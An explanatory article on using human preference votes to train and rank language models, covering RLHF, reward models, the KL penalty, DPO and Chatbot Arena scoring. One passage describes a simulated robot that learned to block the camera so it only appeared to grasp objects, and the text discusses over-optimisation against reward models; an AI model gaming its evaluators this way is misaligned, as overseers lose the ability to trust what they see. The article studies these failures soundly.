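# Human preference data as a measure of helpfulness: RLHF, Chatbot Arena and the gap between what people prefer and what helps them

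## What "helpful" means and how it can be measured

Human preference data record people's choices between answers written by AI systems. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers use these choices to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models, most visibly on Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In both uses, the choices are a proxy for whether the answer helped, which usually nobody has observed.

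A language model computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the words that actually came next. To write, the model picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure takes no account of what a user wants. Given a question, such a model may well produce three more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an "objective mismatch": training rewards a model for capturing the statistics of language, while the user has some goal of their own. For many requests, developers can't train directly for the user's goal because nobody can write it down. The paper gives the example of humour. No formula tells developers whether a reply is funny,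 but most people can tell when they read it, so developers ask people.

### What developers mean by the word

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave a definition that later work on RLHF has borrowed. Writing for the AI company Anthropic, they wanted an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and under "helpful" they put three requirements:

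- The assistant should make a clear attempt at the task or question, as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless doing so is harmful.
- It should ask for details that it needs, and respond with appropriate sensitivity, insight and discretion.
- Ideally it should redirect an ill-informed request. To someone who wants to build a website in assembly language (a notation close to raw machine code), it might suggest a different approach.

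Most of this concerns what an answer looks like. A reader can see whether an answer is concise and makes a clear attempt, but the list doesn't cover whether the attempt works. The third requirement could even lose an assistant votes, since a person set on assembly language may prefer an answer that does what they asked. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues describe helpfulness more ambitiously, as always trying to do what is in people's best interests. They leave open whether the standard is people's preferences, their idealized preferences, their wellbeing or something else, and concede that all three criteria are "at least somewhat subjective".

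OpenAI's researchers borrowed the three words and gave "helpful" a plainer meaning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that a helpful model should "help the user solve their task". This defines helpfulness by its outcome, but their main metric was which output a hired labeler preferred. The labelers had not written the users' requests, so they had to guess what each user wanted, and the paper acknowledges that they may have guessed wrong. It also reports that the team had asked labelers to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. The team kept asking labelers which output was better, although judging helpfulness by reading an output involves much of the same speculation.

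Anthropic's definition has since become more demanding. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that a model should weigh what a person asks for, the goal behind the request, the standards they left unstated, their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term flourishing. They distinguish this from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Someone who asks for one bug fix probably wants a working program, so the model should point out other bugs it notices. A person's choice between two answers probably shows fairly well which one better does what they asked, but it can hardly measure the effect on their long-term flourishing, because nobody can tell from reading two answers which will leave a person better off in a year.

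### What one company asked its raters

However helpfulness is defined, the data depend on the question raters are asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data. Crowdworkers hired online chatted with a model about any text-based task they liked, and at each turn they chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses. The researchers did not try to define these terms and mostly let the workers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". They checked the work only lightly, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for it.

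The workers did get a page of expanded instructions, which told them to ask whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, of the kind a friend or an expert would make. It said a practical question deserved a concise reply, while a painful personal situation might call for empathy. One worked example, about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, criticized a response that invented an exact fare of $317 and approved of one that admitted it had no current information and guessed a few hundred dollars. The page also said "Please fact check the AI" and warned that the model had no internet access and would very often make up websites.

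Workers had been warned about dead web links and asked to check for them, which takes seconds, yet they often preferred responses that contained them. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, and they remark that a dead link is about the easiest falsehood to expose. This suggests a limit to what instructions can do. Trying out a piece of advice takes far more work than checking a link, and the instructions printed in the paper contain no request to do it.

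### Three measurements and a dripping tap

There are at least three ways to find out whether an answer is helpful. A **preference** is a person's choice of one answer over another, usually made after reading both but before using either. A **rating after use** is a person's judgement of an answer after acting on it. **Measured help** is how much better or faster people do a task with an answer than without it or with another answer.

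Take two sets of instructions for fixing a dripping tap. Guide A is short and brisk. The reader turns off the water, removes the handle, unscrews the valve and, at step four, levers off the old rubber washer and presses on a new one. Many modern taps have a ceramic cartridge and no such washer, and the owner of one arrives at step four with the water off and the tap in pieces. Guide B is longer and duller. It starts by having the reader check how far the handle turns, because a quarter turn usually means a cartridge, and then gives separate steps for each kind. With invented figures, the three measurements might come out like this:

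| | Guide A | Guide B | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: share of readers who choose it | 70% | 30% | – |
| Rating after use, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | – |
| Measured help: share who fix the tap within an hour | 40% | 70% | 35% |

The first row records readers' predictions about which guide will help them. The fault in Guide A depends on a fact about their own tap that they have not yet checked.

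Ratings given after use reflect some of the trouble at step four, since people who got stuck there rate the guide lower. But someone who has used only Guide A doesn't know how the repair would have gone with Guide B. Some of those who failed will blame their own clumsiness rather than the guide. And someone whose tap starts dripping again a week later will already have given a good rating.

The third row takes the most work to measure. A researcher has to assign the guides at random, because if people chose their own, the handier ones might mostly pick the same guide and make it look better than it is. Each guide also needs its own group of people, since someone who has fixed the tap with one guide already knows how to do it. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) faced the same constraint in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, a study of question answering, where a person who has solved a problem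 with one plan already knows the answer. A group without a guide is needed for comparison, and here it shows that Guide A, the readers' favourite, added five percentage points to what people could manage alone. Measured help covers only what the researcher decided to count, so the table would not show whether Guide B's readers scratched the chrome or learned anything for next time.

### The assumption, and two ways for it to fail

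A developer who treats preferences as evidence of helpfulness assumes that people pick what helps them. Balepur and colleagues describe this assumption and report that, in their own test, users chose the more helpful plan only slightly more often than they would have by chance. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives a stronger version, in which people state preferences rationally and in line with their long-term objectives. Because developers pool thousands of choices, the assumption need not hold for each one, as long as the more helpful answer tends to win. Whether it does depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

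Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of picking the more helpful of two answers, independently of the others. A single vote is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of 11 voters about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Errors of this kind are noise, and collecting more votes reduces them. Now suppose the less helpful answer has a surface cue, such as a confident tone, that sways voters without making the answer more useful. If the cue lowers each voter's chance of picking the more helpful answer to 40%, a majority of 101 voters picks the less helpful one about 98% of the time. With this kind of error, called bias, collecting more votes only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

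People who call preference data "unreliable" often conflate these two complaints. *RLHF-V* (2023), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, separates them. It divides preference data into what people truly prefer, shallow patterns that happen to accompany the preferred answers, and random variation in wording. The random variation does not bias what a model learns, but it raises the amount of data needed. A bias can go undetected no matter how many choices one collects. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines bias as systematic error and proposes estimating it against a reference set of cases with known values. For helpfulness, measurements of how much answers helped people can supply that reference.

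Agreement between raters is the usual check on quality, but it is a poor test for bias. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of choices, when chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues report about 73% among their labelers. If each comparison had one right answer, and raters were equally accurate and made errors independently, these figures would mean that each person is right roughly 75% and 84% of the time. Combining several raters' choices could then easily correct most of the errors. But raters can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as trusting a dead link. Some disagreement also reflects different preferences rather than error. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long.

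Collecting more data reduces noise only if the new data bring new, independent errors. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Another ten thousand choices from the same people would not average out any quirks they shared. The amount of noise also depends on what raters are comparing. *CleanRM* (2026) observes that feedback is consistent when one response plainly violates an instruction, but much more variable when practical help competes with empathy. It argues that training directly on such feedback biases the reward model, the program that learns from raters' choices to score new answers.

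The standard mathematical models of human feedback do not distinguish between what people prefer and what helps them. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) describes one of the most common, which assumes that people choose with some random error but pick the better option more reliably when the difference is larger. A single number typically sets how reliable they are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that one fixed number cannot describe systematic errors that change with context. This objection seems right to the extent that such errors are common, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats several of them as routine hazards, including a preference for long answers and for certain formatting.

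### Why preferences became the standard signal

Preferences are quick to collect because a rater only has to read two answers and click. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness alone. Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each sitting by having labelers rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Measuring help is slower because someone has to do the task. Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000 on a study of 300 maths and trivia questions, and say limited resources kept them from extending it to coding or games.

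Preference data also doesn't require an answer key, which many requests lack. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in their dataset, while classification and question answering, which a computer can mark automatically, made up about 18%. A developer who trained only on tasks that are easy to mark would miss most of what customers wanted. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback has its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules.

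There is also a moral argument for respecting preferences, which is that a developer is being paternalistic if it overrules what people say they want in favor of what it thinks is better for them. Balepur and colleagues criticize preferences, but they also warn against an "eat your veggies" assistant that does what is good for people without regard to what they like.

How much the proxy misses depends on the request. One of the sample prompts in the OpenAI paper is a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Such a story is only meant to be read, so a choice made on reading it is close to the best measure available. Advice about the dripping tap is used after the choice is made, so a developer who records only the choice never learns whether the advice worked.

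## Training a model on people's choices

To train a model with RLHF, a developer gathers requests, has a model write several answers to each, and pays people to pick the ones they prefer. The developer then trains a reward model to predict those choices, and trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer also decides whose requests to use, who judges the answers and what the judges see, and these decisions determine what "helpful" means in practice.

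### Origins in robotics and video games

The method first worked at scale on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program attempting a task. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not be compared, typically in three to five seconds. A second program, the forerunner of today's reward models, learned to predict these choices, and the first program trained on its predictions as if they were points in a game.

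On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as programs trained on the task's real score. The seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on human choices worked better than training on the real score with a similar method, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

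The contractors kept judging new clips as the programs improved. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly. Developers of language models also often collect comparisons in rounds, using answers from the latest model each time.

A rater's preference between two backflips is close to a measurement of success, because the rater watches the backflips happen. But what raters see can still mislead them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More raters would not have helped much, because they would all have seen the same misleading picture. The researchers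 fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Most written advice has no such fix, because its results happen later and somewhere else.

### Choosing the requests and the answers

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general requests and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. After this step the model usually attempted the task, and they then trained it on preference data.

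OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons, four-fifths of them from customers and the rest written by the contractors. The customers typed theirs into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and the company left out requests that came through customers' own products. For most of the project, it admitted customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. A model trained this way learns what raters like in answers to requests of this sort, which may not carry over to other people's requests.

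The candidate answers came mostly from the model that had learned from the contractors' examples. Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, which limits what they can teach. If every answer about a dripping tap assumes that the tap has a rubber washer, raters cannot favour one that suggests checking this first.

A developer can also remove some surface cues at this stage. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. A longer summary covers more, and people might choose it for that reason alone, so the researchers kept only posts whose posters had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then showed raters a mixture of the posters' summaries and ones from several versions of the model.

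### Choosing and instructing the raters

Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers screened applicants on how well they spotted sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, and how well they answered delicate requests. Of the 19 contractors who later filled in a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of the contractors and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

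The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but reversed this order for the final evaluation. A labeler following the instructions could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other during evaluation. The researchers also told labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately.

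The instructions reprinted in the paper ask for accurate information but do not tell labelers to look anything up. Labelers could not see where a customer meant to use the text. They generally had to skip requests that required expertise they lacked, which avoided some uninformed votes but left less data on specialist questions.

The summarisation project came closer to having raters use the answer. Raters read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean before they read the original post and compared the summaries. This step briefly put them in the position of real readers, who use a summary to avoid reading the original. Stiennon and colleagues found that it brought out ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. Raters could also check every claim against the post, which made the summaries easier to judge than most chatbot answers.

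The same project took unusual care to ensure that its raters agreed with the researchers. In earlier work, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the researchers trained each rater on a shared set of examples, explained their own choices, kept only the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. On a subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%, with overlapping margins of error).

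This shows that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post, but it can't show that the standard is good. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. They may have pointed out things their colleagues had missed, or they may just have persuaded each other to agree.

Stiennon's team also found that taking the most common choice among three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected only one choice per comparison, so that they could cover more comparisons with the same labour. Ouyang's team did the same to save money. This is reasonable if the errors are mostly noise, because a reward model averages over many similar comparisons. But it means that for most individual comparisons, nobody knows whether a second rater would have agreed.

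### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model, by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single score. To fit the scores to people's choices they need a formula that connects the two, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

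The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater actually chose:

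$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose A over B. If the reward model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.693. If it gives A a lead of 2, it predicts that A will win 88% of the time, and the average loss rises to 0.927 because 40 people chose B. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the lead is ln(1.5), or about 0.405, and the model predicts exactly 60%. The size of the lead therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was. It doesn't directly measure how much better A is, so a trivial advantage that everyone notices will produce a larger lead than a serious one that few people notice.

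The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the choices it predicts. Both OpenAI teams therefore set the zero point so that answers written by people averaged a score of 0. Even when both answers in a pair are useless, one is still chosen as better, so a score cannot show whether an answer was better than no answer at all. Measuring help requires that comparison.

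Chaudhari and colleagues also list two of the formula's assumptions about people: that a user's objective can be expressed as a numerical score, and that a machine-learning model can approximate it. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores would fit all three preferences. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, since people sometimes slip even when one option is plainly better. This accounts for noise but not bias, so if raters consistently favour confident answers, the reward model will learn to reward confidence.

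Reward models predict people's choices about as well as other people do. Ouyang and colleagues' model predicted the choices of the labelers it learned from 72% of the time and those of other labelers 70% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models were also sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the larger model preferred the original 97% of the time.

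Fitting a reward model to people's choices can make a bias in those choices worse. Stiennon's team asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, human raters preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The model had learned to favour length more strongly than the people whose choices it was trained on.

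### Training against the scores

The developer now has the language model write answers to new requests, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both OpenAI teams used the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small adjustments of this kind. No person reads the answers at this stage. Stiennon's team had collected about 65,000 human comparisons, and the reward model then scored about a million summaries in each main training run.

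If the reward model were perfect, the developer could simply maximise the score. Since it isn't, both teams subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise the average of} \quad r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the request and y the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3 times β. The developer chooses β. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small one lets it move further away to get a higher reward.

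Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. An unfamiliar answer may score highly only because the training data included no rejected answers like it. If the penalty is too weak, the scores can keep rising while raters' opinion of the answers falls, a problem known as over-optimisation.

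Preference training can also damage abilities that labelers aren't asked to judge. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β did not fully fix this and made the reward much lower. Mixing in some of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text, worked better. This did not noticeably change how much the labelers liked the answers, so their preferences had given little sign of the damage.

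### What happens to a 60% majority

One can work out exactly where this training leads if it runs to completion. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model, π*, gives each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Dividing by Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one.

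Take the two answers from before. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, so A's reward is higher by 0.405. Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.405/β):

| β | Odds of A against B | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

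When β is 1, the model gives A as often as raters chose it, but when β is 0.1, it gives A almost every time even if only a slight majority of raters chose it. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. Actual shifts are smaller than the table suggests because real models choose among a vast number of possible answers and developers stop training well before the theoretical optimum. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives A only 10% of the time, training with β at 0.1 raises this to about 87%.

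The calculation is the same whether or not A helps more than B. If A does help more, the amplification is very useful, because individual raters who are right only 60% of the time can produce a model that nearly always gives the better answer. This is a large part of the case for RLHF, and it explains how a model can become more reliable than the people who trained it.

The invented figures for the dripping tap show the opposite case. Seventy per cent of readers chose Guide A over Guide B, although 40% of people fixed their tap with Guide A and 70% did with Guide B. If a model gives out each guide half the time, 55% of its users succeed. If the model is then trained on the readers' choices with β at 0.1, at the optimum it gives out Guide A more than 99.9% of the time, even though only 70% of readers chose it. The success rate drops to about 40%, compared with 35% for people with no guide.

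A 60% majority for A can also hide differences between people. Every rater might slightly prefer A, or 60% might always prefer A while 40% always prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same scores in both cases, and the trained model gives A to nearly everyone. In the second case, 40% of users almost never get the answer they want, even though the data clearly recorded their preference. Ouyang and colleagues raise a related concern, that following the average preference may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority. They suggest models that can adapt to different groups' preferences.

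### Skipping the reward model

Many developers now use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. The solution above says which model is best for a given reward. Read backwards, it says which reward would make a given model the best one: β times the logarithm of π/π₀, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. That term cancels when one subtracts B's reward from A's, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

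$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

The developer can now adjust the language model directly until this formula predicts the raters' choices. The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both can become less likely than they were at the start, as long as the rejected one falls further. The paper reports results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods, with hardly any tuning. The data mean much the same under DPO as before. In the example above, with β at 0.1, DPO also produces a model that gives A about 98% of the time. It needs no separate reward model and much less engineering, but it still assumes that the developer wants what the raters chose.

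### How the trained models did

In an early study, Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to summarize Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit users themselves 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. Raters preferred the best model trained on feedback even more often, but it had also learned to write longer summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, the rate at which raters preferred its summaries fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%.

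Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Not all of this came from preference training, since InstructGPT had first been trained on answers written by contractors. Labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version that had only had that earlier training, which is a fairer measure of what preference training added.

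Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the 40 labelers who produced its training data. Contractors who had produced none of that data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the labelers did. But these contractors came from the same hiring companies, so they may have shared habits with the first group. They had taken no screening test, yet they agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labelers did (77% against 73%).

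There is also some evidence that preference training improved more than the style of the answers. On tasks where an answer should only use information supplied in the request, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers judged this too, but they could check the answer against the text in front of them. On a set of questions designed to catch common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Neither project measured whether people got more done with the model's answers, and at the time the models often failed to attempt the task at all, which a rater can see at a glance. As models improve, the remaining faults are more likely to be like those in Guide A.

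### Preference training alongside other rewards

Developers now have several other sources of reward. Software can check the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run a program against a set of tests, without a rater. For an open-ended request, the developer can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a person or a model mark answers against it. In AI feedback, a model replaces the rater in choosing between two answers. Whoever writes the model's instructions decides what it should favour, much as whoever wrote the raters' guidelines did before.

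*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that trained Meta's AI chatbot on a mixture of rewards, starting from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The baseline used two reward models, one for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3. The researchers fitted the helpfulness model to trained annotators' choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. In other versions they added a third reward, which predicted whether a real user would react to a message with a heart. For each request the chatbot wrote four answers, and the researchers trained it on the one selected using the rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

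Eight years after the backflip experiment, annotators' preferences carried the most weight in this system. Their comparisons included reasoning tasks as well as conversation and instruction-following, so the preferences covered more than taste. When Han and colleagues report that adding the heart reward slightly lowered helpfulness, they mean that the score predicting annotators' choices went down. They tried the hearts because they doubted that annotators following written guidelines represent ordinary users.

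These weights come from one experiment, and other companies' models may rely much more on checkable rewards. Xiao and Zhu's recent textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026), is a rough guide to what engineers are expected to know. It still gives human preferences a central place in its chapter on alignment, with sections on RLHF, DPO and the automatic generation of preference data, and it covers training models to reason through problems in a separate chapter. This division makes sense because a checker only works when a request has a right answer, and many don't. For those, a developer can write a rubric or ask another model, but someone or something still has to read the answer and judge it.

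## Ranking models by public votes: Chatbot Arena

OpenAI's labelers mostly compared answers to other people's requests, whereas on Arena the person who writes the request also judges the answers. The site uses these votes to rank finished models from many companies. The project began in spring 2023 under LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, and later moved to its own site (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). Arena Intelligence Inc. now runs it. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena reported more than five million in February 2026.

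### How a battle works

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't simply reward a company they like. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because they saw no way to make thousands of strangers apply the same marking scheme.

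Chatbot Arena favours the pairs of models whose results will reduce uncertainty most, which are often models of similar strength. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. When Arena calculates the scores, it gives less weight to votes on models that have been paired often, so that the uneven pairing does not distort the ranking.

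Arena also discards some votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that since July 2025 the site has limited how many battles it keeps for each very common prompt, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops conversations where the user tried to find out which model was answering, less than 4% of the total. Careless voters are harder to catch. Chiang and colleagues tested a statistical method on 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the method flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second.

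A redesign in May 2025 changed what the votes measure by letting people continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that both see the winning answer from the previous round. About 30% of the votes analysed in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* came from these later rounds. Counting them lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many long conversations are in the data.

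The second change brought in people who had not come to compare models. Arena also lets visitors chat with a single model, and since March 2026 it has turned 10% of these sessions into battles. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting the resulting votes in May, and they involve longer and harder requests and more programming. They also contained two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them.

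### What a gap between scores means

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that developers use to train reward models. The difference is that a reward model gives a score to each answer, while Arena gives one to each AI model. It then stretches the scores onto a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

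Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Leaving ties aside, smaller leads correspond to these shares of the vote:

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 39 | 56% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The top models in the ranking have similar scores. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives Arena's main table as reported on 30 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 22nd with 1488. With a gap of 39 points, people who compared the two models on 100 requests and never called a tie would be expected to choose Gemini 4 Carbon about 56 times.

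Each score has a 95% confidence interval. It was ±10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon, based on 4,255 votes, and ±4 for Kimi K3, based on 45,111. If the two errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 28 and 50 points, which would give the leader between 54% and 57% of the vote. Intervals narrow as votes come in. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from 12 October, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 1525 ±9, based on 4,892 votes. Seven weeks later, the model's score was 1520 ±5, based on 28,856 votes.

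Chiang and colleagues proposed ranking a model below another only when their intervals don't overlap. Under this rule, the first four models in the November table share first place, although the table numbers them one to four. A company that announces it has reached number one may lose that lead within the next few thousand votes.

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, so they would be just as narrow if every voter had the same bias. A single score also doesn't show where a model is strong. A model could win 56% of votes by being slightly better at everything, or by being far better at programming and slightly worse at most other things. For someone choosing a model for one kind of work, Arena's separate ranking for that category is more useful, though its intervals are wider because it has fewer votes.

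Like reward model scores, Arena scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so Arena sets the scale by fixing one model's score. For its 2025 analysis, it fixed Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, at 1114. Because the scores are relative, a rise of 100 points between two generations of models doesn't show that more people are getting good enough answers.

The "both are bad" button comes closer to measuring that, but its meaning has shifted over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose even among voters tracked over time by network address, which identifies people imperfectly, and for easy prompts in English. In 2024, the stronger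 model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people became harder to satisfy as AI improved. They estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). This is reassuring for the ranking, since the comparisons stayed stable while people's standards rose. But the rate at which voters reject both answers, the only absolute judgement Arena collects, can't be compared across years without correcting for those rising standards.

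### How crowd votes compare with experts' judgements

Chiang and colleagues compared the crowd's votes with those of more careful judges. They randomly selected 160 battles between OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model from Meta, and did the same for GPT-4-Turbo and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers told them to check facts with a search engine, and each comparison took three to five minutes.

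The crowd agreed with individual experts between 73% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time on one pair of models and 79% on the other. The researchers attribute most of the gap between these rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

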